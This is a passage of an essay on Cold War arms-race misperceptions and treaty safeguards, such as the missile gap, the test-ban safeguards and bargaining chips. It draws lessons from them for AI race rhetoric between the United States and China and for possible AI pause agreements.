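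Heisenberg made a version of Einstein's argument in Germany. In 1942 he told political leaders that Germany should continue its uranium research because the Americans were probably working on the same thing, as Walker recounts in a blog post for the Deutsches Museum. He was right about the Americans, and the argument helped keep the research funded. But Germany didn't race to build a bomb, because the army still thought one would come too late to affect the war.

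A race with the Soviet Union did follow. Soviet spies copied much of the American work, and the country tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is hard to test, but few governments would have spent so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime.

The American bomb project did not begin with a published plan. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt privately, and Roosevelt did not approve a serious effort until October 1941, after British scientists had secretly reported that a bomb was feasible. Nobody was trying to negotiate a nuclear pause with Hitler, so there was also no agreement to undermine. The case shows how harmful it can be to misjudge a rival, and how hard it is to stop once the mistake is discovered. It provides little evidence about whether a pessimistic plan can undermine an agreement.

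### The missile gap

The second case comes closer. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel of outside experts presented the top-secret Gaither Report, named after the panel's first director, to President Eisenhower's National Security Council. The report began with questions about fallout shelters, and more than ninety people worked on it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

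The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets might have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could destroy American bombers on the ground. It wanted to increase the first American ICBM force from the planned 80 missiles to 600 and build fallout shelters nationwide. These proposals would cost about $44 billion over five years, when the defence budget was $38 billion a year. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the declassified text as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

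Much of this was a fallback plan, since the shelters were for use if deterrence failed. The panel also stressed "the great importance of a continuing attempt" to reach a dependable agreement on limiting arms, but in the last lines of an appendix. The rest of the report took Soviet ambitions for granted. The panel had found nothing since 1945 to refute the view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, so anyone who doubted that view had to disprove it. The panel's timetable of the two sides' relative strength compared existing American programmes with "assumed Russian programs".

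Those assumptions were badly wrong. The table below combines figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of Defense, and the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | Soviet ICBMs deployed |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
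| CIA, late 1957 | 100 in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 at the end of 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| National estimate, 1959 | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 | about 4 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place | about 4 |

The last figure in the table comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Belfield, following the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, says American intelligence counted exactly four Soviet missiles in 1961. The official estimate was still somewhat too high, but low enough to end the scare. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer ICBMs than its rival during the supposed gap.

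The error arose partly because, until January 1960, the Pentagon estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build if they tried, and politicians compared those estimates with the number the United States actually planned to build. The Air Force, which gave the highest estimates, also stood to gain from a larger missile programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power. He wanted the benefits of racing without the expense, and his boasts helped convince the Americans that they had to race.

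The public learned of the numbers through leaks as well as speeches. Newspapers were writing about the Gaither Report by December 1957. In July 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop published figures, based on intelligence estimates, projecting that the Soviets would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and the Americans 70. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article published in the following months, reported that Pentagon sources thought the Soviet figures optimistic, but said there was "every reason to believe" that the Russians would meet them.

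The same report had very different effects on two presidents. Eisenhower, who had photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, raised defence spending slightly and did not adopt the panel's programme. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and, once in office, paid for many of the missiles the panel had wanted. Ignorance does not explain the difference, because according to Day it's a myth that nobody told Kennedy the truth before he became president. Other evidence against the gap was available before the election. In April 1960, an official working group reported that it could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site. The Arms Control Association thinks Kennedy chose the Air Force's numbers over those he heard from Eisenhower's officials.

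Domestic politics drove much of the build-up, with help from secret intelligence. The Gaither Report made the alarm somewhat more credible, but Sputnik would have frightened Americans without it, and the United States already had several missile programmes under way. Kennedy kept enlarging the missile force even after the September 1961 estimate provided better information, and by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs.

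The Soviet Union then began to race in earnest. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and by about the end of the decade the Soviets had more ICBMs than the Americans. This is the best historical example of the loop Merton described, in which a false belief in a race helps to create a real one. Some of the causal links are weaker than Belfield suggests. He presents the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October 1961, as a reply to an American speech that had exposed Khrushchev's bluff nine days earlier, but Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech.

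The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) assumed that no arms control agreement with the Soviet Union would be in effect during the roughly five years it covered. Washington and Moscow signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963. Officials can evidently make fallback plans for a world without an agreement while their colleagues negotiate one. But this assumption was secret, so it could not have discouraged the public or alarmed Moscow.

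### Soviet biological weapons

In the third case, the Soviet Union wrongly assumed it was in a race. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

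Belfield describes this as another mistaken race, in which the Soviets thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. Some evidence supports this. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed in a hidden American effort until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no trace of one. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, has suggested that American intelligence reinforced Soviet suspicions by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret biological programme as part of a deception operation.

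But Alibek's belief may not have been what motivated the leadership. A government that asks scientists to break a treaty has good reason to tell them that the other side is breaking it too. The Soviet programme also dated from the 1920s, so fear of American cheating can't have started it. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which also brought money to his field. The army and the institutes already working on biological weapons had jobs and budgets to protect.

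A simpler explanation is that if the Americans had really disarmed, cheating would give the Soviet Union a weapon that nobody else had. A government that finds this attractive is in a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat whatever it expects of its rival. Proof of American honesty should therefore have ended a programme that rested on fear, but not one that sought this advantage. According to Alibek, his superiors wanted the delegation to report an American weapons programme even though it had found none. That counts against fear as the main motive, at least by 1991, although it's one man's account of the last weeks of the Soviet Union.

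The Americans publicly renounced the weapons, and no published American plan for coping with Soviet cheating seems to have played any part. Destroying the weapons was the kind of sacrifice that ought to reassure a rival, but it could not reassure the Soviets while they had no way of checking that it had happened.

### The hydrogen bomb

The United States correctly assumed that its rival was racing to build a hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American physicists and officials wanted a crash programme to build this weapon, which could be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They thought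 that a country that broke the pledge would have to test its bomb, and that others would detect the test.

President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In the usual account of the meeting, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said they could, he replied that there was no choice. Their answer did not establish whether the Russians would hold back if the Americans did. Like Nicholson in his memorandum on the Persian railway, Truman passed over the case in which neither side built.

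The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, later the country's best-known dissident, had joined a team studying it in 1948. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. This is an informed guess, since Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and did not sit in on Stalin's decisions, but the early start of the Soviet work makes it more believable. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

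Even so, Truman may still have had a choice. Oppenheimer's committee argued that if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later made a similar case for waiting. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Under this argument for waiting, pausing alone was worth about as much as a joint race in the first payoff table. The trust threshold then falls to zero, and a country that prefers a joint pause can hold back even if it expects its rival to race.

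The committee's case for restraint therefore relied on the atomic bombs the United States already had as a fallback. Nobody had published that argument, because the committee's report was secret. A senator revealed the existence of the debate on television in November 1949, and Congress and the military then pressed Truman to approve the new bomb. The Soviet atomic test was only months old, so he would probably have faced much the same pressure whatever anyone had written.

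### How often are such fears wrong?

Belfield also lists the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but the Soviets built fewer than a hundred of the main type. Because he was looking for mistaken races, his examples don't show how often such fears are wrong. To find that out, someone would have to collect every case in which a government thought it was in a race and count the times it was right. Belfield has said he would like somebody to do this.

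Governments also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival. Houghton's study of American nuclear intelligence found that, before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, officials, scientists and intelligence analysts generally thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Their estimate was almost four years late. Someone who knew only that case would conclude that governments should worry more about races.

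Overestimates of a rival may be more common than underestimates, at least in countries with a large arms industry and competitive elections. The Air Force and Kennedy both gained from a high estimate of Soviet strength, and hardly anyone gained from a low one. But a rival that is racing usually tries to hide it, which pushes estimates down.

AI may be harder to judge than missiles because the American spy planes and satellites that could photograph launch sites cannot show what software can do. The Bulletin article cites a warning by Missy Cummings, an AI expert, that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match it. Khrushchev did this with only a few boasts about missiles. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, Americans who cite China to justify a sprint may be repeating the mistake of 1957.

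Belfield's main advice is to find out whether the rival is sprinting before starting a sprint. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where the computing power is, and how governments spend money. A fallback plan could name who should collect this evidence and which findings would end the sprint. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, so when Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, all he could do was leave.

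## When did preparing for failure help an agreement?

Governments have often prepared for a treaty to fail while they were still negotiating it, sometimes in public and as part of the deal. Nuclear testing allows a rough comparison. The United States had made little preparation to resume testing when it paused its tests in 1958, but it had made a great deal when it signed a treaty in 1963.

### A pause with no way back

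In March 1958 the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested them. That August President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then went nearly three years without a full-scale test, according to the Arms Control Association, although France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The negotiators got stuck on verification because the United States wanted inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to agree on a treaty first and on how to check it afterwards.

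The testing pause was based only on matching announcements. When the United States extended its suspension in 1959, the Soviet Union replied that it would not test again until another country did, as Time reported. On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. American intelligence had expected this, and the White House issued a statement about two hours later, according to the U.S. State Department.

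Replying with tests was harder because the United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. In his history of the period, William Ogle calls the return to testing "technically agonizing" and very costly. The Soviet series, which included 14 explosions of more than a megaton, one of them the largest ever, showed every sign of careful preparation. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April.

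American laboratories had kept their designers working on weapons during the pause, but the country had not maintained its test sites. The laboratories had about 30 weapons waiting for full tests, according to Time's *The Atom*.

The people who complained most about this had often disliked the pause to begin with, and the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles anyway. The greater harm may have been to the next agreement. By early 1962, Time reported, Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for test preparations as well as tests, although Moscow was already resisting inspections for tests alone. A country that can restart testing quickly can wait for evidence that its rival has tested. If restarting takes many months, it also has to worry about its rival's preparations, which are much harder to check.

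### Four conditions for a treaty

By 1963 a limited ban had real support in Washington. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports that 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of one in late May. That was about half the number needed to approve a treaty. Talks in Moscow that July began with a ban on all tests and stalled again over how to monitor underground ones. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that the negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, and reached agreement after 12 days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

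The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and lead the country to lower its guard. This was the reverse of the usual worry that preparing for failure undermines an agreement. The chiefs made their support conditional on four "safeguards", whose text is in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

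- Safeguard A was a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests to improve American weapons.
- Safeguard B was modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
- Safeguard C was the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
- Safeguard D was a better ability to detect violations and to follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

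Safeguard C would provide what the United States had lacked in August 1961. Safeguards B, C and D would all protect the country if the Soviet Union cheated, and a fallback of that kind lowers the trust threshold. Safeguard A, however, would improve American weapons even if the Soviet Union complied.

Kennedy met the leaders of both parties in the Senate and on 10 September gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the safeguards. One senator's speech, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, described the fear that Americans would trust the treaty's words so much that they ignored the chance of a violation. The senator was reassured by Kennedy's promise to stay ready to test.

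The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service thinks the assurances were instrumental in winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and that the Senate followed him. The treaty got 14 more votes than it needed, so it might have passed without Dirksen. Approval would have been much harder to win if the Joint Chiefs had testified against it.

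In this case, the insurance effect came mainly from reassuring American generals and senators. Soviet leaders could read the same promises, but the treaty still came into force on 10 October. The Soviet Union also kept testing underground, so an American plan to do the same was not much of a threat.

Gerber (2023) notes in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* that underground testing increased after the treaty. In 1971 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but argues that it also helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

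Safeguard C, meanwhile, declined. Staying ready to test in the atmosphere was expensive, and underground tests had made it less useful. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress prohibited any spending on it. Once the treaty looked secure, few people had much reason to defend the protection against cheating, while the laboratories and the armed services still wanted the programme that improved their weapons.

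The safeguards can't have caused the failure to ban all tests in 1963, because talks on a full ban had broken down before Kennedy promised the safeguards. But they committed the government to a large testing programme that any later full ban would have to end, and a comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996.

An AI agreement could go the same way. If companies accepted a limit on the size of training runs in exchange for a promise of unrestricted research on more efficient algorithms, much of the race could continue under the treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would also ban dangerous research to prevent this.

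### When insurance was not enough

On 11 August 1995 President Clinton endorsed a ban on all nuclear tests, however small. The Independent reported that he had turned down a Pentagon request to allow explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT. In his statement, he also announced six safeguards that defined the conditions under which the United States would join the ban (White House, 1995).

Most of the safeguards updated the 1963 list. The main addition was Stockpile Stewardship, a programme of experiments for checking weapons without exploding them. The sixth safeguard provided for withdrawal from the treaty. In the version that reached the Senate, the secretaries of defence and energy would certify every year that the weapons were safe and reliable. If they couldn't, and the president concluded that only testing would restore confidence, the United States would withdraw.

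In 1999, Senate Democrats tried to strengthen these promises by making them conditions of the Senate's approval. Joseph Biden, then a senator, explained that such conditions bind the next president, while a president's policy statement does not. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Henry Shelton, supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, said "We do not have any problems with the safeguards", and the Senate adopted them without objection. It then voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

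Many opponents thought that only a test could prove a weapon worked, and that other countries could test in secret. Two weeks after Clinton announced his decision, Spring (1995), in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*, had presented it as a major step towards the end of America as a nuclear power. Protection against cheating does little to reassure a senator who thinks the country would be worse off even if everyone complied. Stockpile Stewardship did address that concern, but only for people who believed it would work and that future governments would pay for it.

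The Congressional Research Service expects safeguards to matter most to undecided senators, because bargaining changes votes more often than debate does. In 1999 the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was nearly twenty votes short, probably too many for safeguards to win over. Still, the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and had not resumed ten years after the vote. The stewardship programme may have helped by giving the weapons laboratories a way to do their job without testing.

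### Weapons built to be given up

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or threatens to build, so that it can trade the weapon away for restraint by a rival. Unlike a safeguard, it isn't meant to remain after a treaty is signed. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) argues that the United States should use this approach with Russia and China, expanding its nuclear forces slightly while proposing a treaty to limit all three countries' arsenals. He partly credits the approach for several Cold War agreements, though he admits that cause and effect are hard to establish.

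One of those agreements is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the bargaining chip was a missile defence system called Safeguard. President Nixon proposed it in early 1969 to stop accidental or small attacks, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to slow the growth of the Soviet missile force and thought Safeguard gave them the leverage to do it. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), the Soviets preferred a treaty on missile defences alone and formally proposed one in December 1970. In January 1970, the State Department had expected that going ahead with Safeguard would improve the American bargaining position only "somewhat".

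Congress was less keen. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of official briefing notes, conceded that the full system could not have passed "under any circumstances", and that a smaller version with four sites tended to win support only as a bargaining chip rather than as a defence.

In 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviets accepted. They had decided that they didn't want a race in missile defence, and the proposal would let them keep the system they already had around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger then spent a year or so trying to get more sites, and had to settle for a much smaller system than they wanted, according to the National Security Archive. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* reports that Kenneth Rush, the deputy defence secretary, afterwards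 called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreement.

Rush's word seems about right. The Soviets had their own reasons to limit missile defences, but they had more to gain from a limit while the Americans were building a defence system. In return, the Americans got a separate agreement that capped the number of missile launchers.

The better-known case ended with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO adopted its dual-track decision, which was to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer negotiations on limits in the meantime. The deployment was a fallback plan that the Soviet Union could reduce or prevent by agreeing to limits.

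For several years the decision seemed to make things worse. Some people in Moscow saw it as the "last drop" that left them nothing to lose by invading Afghanistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*. Huge crowds protested in Western Europe. When the missiles began to arrive in 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks and stayed away until 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In December 1987 the two sides agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Three and a half years later they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016).

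President George H. W. Bush credited military strength, claiming in 1992: "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner disputes this in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, pointing out that Mikhail Gorbachev and two of his senior officials, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military power had intimidated them. None of these witnesses is neutral, since Bush was running for re-election and few leaders would like to admit that a rival had frightened them into a treaty.

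The American missiles were already arriving in 1983, and the Soviet leaders of the time responded by leaving the arms talks. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, did things that the missiles don't explain. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987 without an American promise to do the same, let American scientists place seismic equipment near a Soviet test site, and accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did.

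So the missiles were not enough to produce the treaty, though it is less clear whether the treaty needed them. Without them, Gorbachev would have had to give up the SS-20s for nothing. He might have done so eventually, but his generals would have found it harder to accept. I think a Soviet leader who wanted a treaty could use the deployment to help reach one, while a leader who didn't could cite it as a reason to leave the talks. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, warns that few people predicted the outcome and that the deployment had earlier contributed to the collapse of détente, the calmer relations of the 1970s.

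The offer's success also surprised the side that made it. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, most NATO governments thought the new missiles were necessary in their own right but lacked the political will to rule out giving them all up. They considered complete success unlikely, and when it came, it brought the alliance close to a crisis. The Soviet response in 1970 had similarly caught Kissinger off guard. A rival may accept an offer that a government makes mainly to look reasonable.

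### The chips that nobody traded

The launcher agreement of 1972 did not cover MIRV, an American invention that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. Briefing notes from that May listed the omission as an advantage, because the agreement would interrupt Soviet programmes but not American ones.

The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1970, but the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so American officials were soon worrying that their own land-based missiles were vulnerable. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the decision to leave MIRVs out of the agreement a mistake and an example of "self-defeating power". *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this decision hurt the United States. Soviet MIRVs were less accurate than Washington believed, and in 1980 about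 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on land, where the United States could target them, compared with 24 per cent of American warheads. Keeping MIRVs may have helped the United States militarily, but it didn't restrain the arms race.

Long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, show how a bargaining chip acquires defenders. In January 1976 President Ford's officials considered limiting the number of American ships that could carry them in exchange for limits on the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* from 19 January records Vice President Nelson Rockefeller calling cruise missiles the country's best new frontier. He wanted to keep the option of a land-based version that could reach the Soviet Union from America, although nobody had a programme to build one. Kissinger complained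 that nobody had "the foggiest idea" how many ships would carry the missiles.

Two days later in Moscow, Kissinger suggested allowing 250 Backfires and about 25 American ships with 10 to 15 launchers each until 1982. Scowcroft (1976), in *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT*, advised Ford that these limits would expire at about the time the ship programme peaked, so the United States could then use the missiles as leverage in the next talks or deploy more of them. But Admiral James Holloway told the meeting that the Navy had no programme for putting the missiles on surface ships, and that only six ships could carry them by the end of 1982. Ford had been about to trade away something that hardly existed, and he said he was "dumbfounded".

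Holloway later wrote that he told Ford the Joint Chiefs would oppose the deal, that everyone else at the table supported it, and that Ford gave way. The minutes don't fully support his account, since they show the deputy defence secretary, William Clements, calling it "a very poor trade". Holloway also remembered stricter limits than the ones in the documents. But the deal did fall through, and the Navy kept its Tomahawk missile. Twelve years later, Holloway says, Kissinger told him the decision might have been right.

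The cruise missile programme may have been right for the Navy, which came to rely on the Tomahawk, but the missile had become too valuable to trade away as a bargaining chip. A 1977 article on the missile, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), included the question "Bargaining Chip or Defense Bargain" in its title. By June 1978 the *New York Times* described the programme as the most extensive and expensive weapons development in the Defense Department's history.

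In 1977 the United States also began developing a version of the Tomahawk that soldiers could launch from trucks. It was one of two kinds of missile that NATO deployed in Europe in 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union later scrapped their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles under the INF Treaty. The Navy's Tomahawk had the same engine and guidance system, but it had the Navy's support, whereas NATO had offered to remove the ground-launched version, which also drew crowds of protesters.

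Any weapon can look like a bargaining chip before negotiations begin. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon told officials at the start of his second term that he wanted a strong defence mainly as a source of bargaining chips. Treaties can also bring commitments to spend more on weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which favours modernizing American nuclear weapons, notes that governments often sought Senate support for arms treaties by promising to fund that modernization in full.

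### What separated help from harm

The table compares six of these preparations.

| Preparation | What could the rival do to end it? | Main purpose | Who wanted to keep it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness for atmospheric tests, 1963 | Nothing, but it stayed unused if the rival complied | Protection against cheating | Few people | Helped the treaty pass, then lapsed |
| Underground testing, 1963 | Nothing | Better weapons | Laboratories and armed services | Helped the treaty pass, then grew |
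| Safeguard missile defence | Accept limits on both sides | Defence and leverage | The White House more than Congress | Largely given up in 1972 |
| MIRV | Nothing in the 1972 deal | Advantage | White House and armed services | Soviets copied it |
| Ship-based cruise missiles | Limit the Backfire, briefly | Leverage, then advantage | The Navy | Kept |
| NATO missiles in Europe | Give up the SS-20s | Leverage and defence of allies | Some NATO governments | Given up in 1987, after a crisis |

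These six cases suggest why the same kind of preparation sometimes helped an agreement and sometimes didn't. They are too few to establish a rule, and they all come from one rivalry and are known mostly from American documents.

Moscow could get rid of the NATO missiles by giving up its own, but it had no comparable way to remove MIRVs. An AI plan that describes only what a country will do if talks fail resembles the MIRV case. It would give a rival more reason to negotiate if it also included what the country would stop doing in return. But the dual-track decision took eight years to produce a treaty, and an AI race may not leave that much time.

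It also helps if a government can undo what it has prepared. In *SALT Begins*, Tal writes that Nixon and Kissinger were careful to present the second phase of Safeguard as adaptable to any agreement. The INF Treaty worked partly because inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed and count them. A trained AI model is a poor bargaining chip by this standard, since its owner can delete one copy and keep another, and engineers don't forget what they learned by building it. A country could more easily trade away a data centre it has planned but not built.

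Whether preparing for failure helps an agreement also depends on what the weapons are for. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in 1961 that arms control should favour weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack, because a country that can survive being cheated has less reason to strike first. But a government can use this argument selectively. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that in the talks leading to the 1991 START treaty, Washington called Soviet heavy missiles destabilizing and played down the same danger in its own accurate new weapons. The talks still produced deep cuts, so seeking advantage doesn't always prevent a treaty, though a side that is strong enough can make the other give up more.

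The history of the 1963 safeguards suggests that plans to protect a country against cheating tend to decay. An idle test site makes little money for anyone, and an AI company has little reason to pay for staff and chips that it will use only if a pause collapses. A government that relies on such a fallback would probably have to fund it separately and check every year that it still works. Plans that also give their owners an advantage are hard to end. If a company's fallback is to build the most capable AI for defence, it will want to keep that system even if its rivals agree to stop. Those rivals have good reason to ask whether the company would give the system up before they sign anything.

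## Has talk of an AI race changed what governments and the public want?

American presidents, senators and chief executives have said for years that their country is in an AI race with China. If talk of a race makes people give up on restraint, the effect of this claim should be easier to find than the effect of any single fallback plan, because many voters have heard the claim and few have read such a plan.

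### The story and the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that both the race narrative and an actual race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Talk of a race can do this even without a real one if people come to see ethical and safety concerns as "impediments", a risk described in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

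Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding in a 2026 chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing race to AGI as one between mostly American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others, traces who spread the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese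 companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

This shows that companies found the story useful. It is weaker evidence that the story changed policy, because companies in most industries lobby against regulation even without a foreign rival to point to. Transformer also has an interest in the question, since its editor co-wrote the paper and its main funder also paid for some of the research groups whose influence the article describes.

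In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, the editors say they think the arms race framing matters less for its accuracy than for its power to narrow political choices until it comes true. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, describes how domestic pressure can trap states in a competition as much as strategic need can. Verity Harding, who directs the project, expects countries to compete over AI anyway, but thinks that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room to work together. The essays offer history and argument, but don't compare what a government did after hearing race talk with what it would otherwise have done.

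The most direct evidence is a single remark. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If the participant was right, this would be an example of the signalling effect, with an American document weakening the people in Beijing who might support a pause. But the remark is second-hand, and a Chinese participant speaking to an American might have wanted to blame Washington.

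### What the two governments write

Race language is common in American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Democrats use it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing that May. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that "we want to win against China".

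By contrast, China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites an October 2023 initiative in which China's foreign ministry supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI drafted the treaty described earlier, so it has an interest in finding such signals.

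China also uses competitive language, and its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 helped cause the American alarm. Documents that profess peaceful aims prove little by themselves, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed. A government's use of money and computing power is harder to fake. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need.

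American policy doesn't always match the government's talk of a race. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022. The Trump administration talks about the race at least as forcefully, yet it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing.

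The Biden and Trump administrations had different ideas of winning. Some of Biden's officials thought that whoever reached AGI first might dominate permanently, which was a reason to keep chips from China. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said that winning means the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Because talk of winning the race fits both policies, it can't explain why a government chose one of them. It may do more to rule out a third option, slowing down, by making it sound like surrender. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

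### What players do in a simulated race

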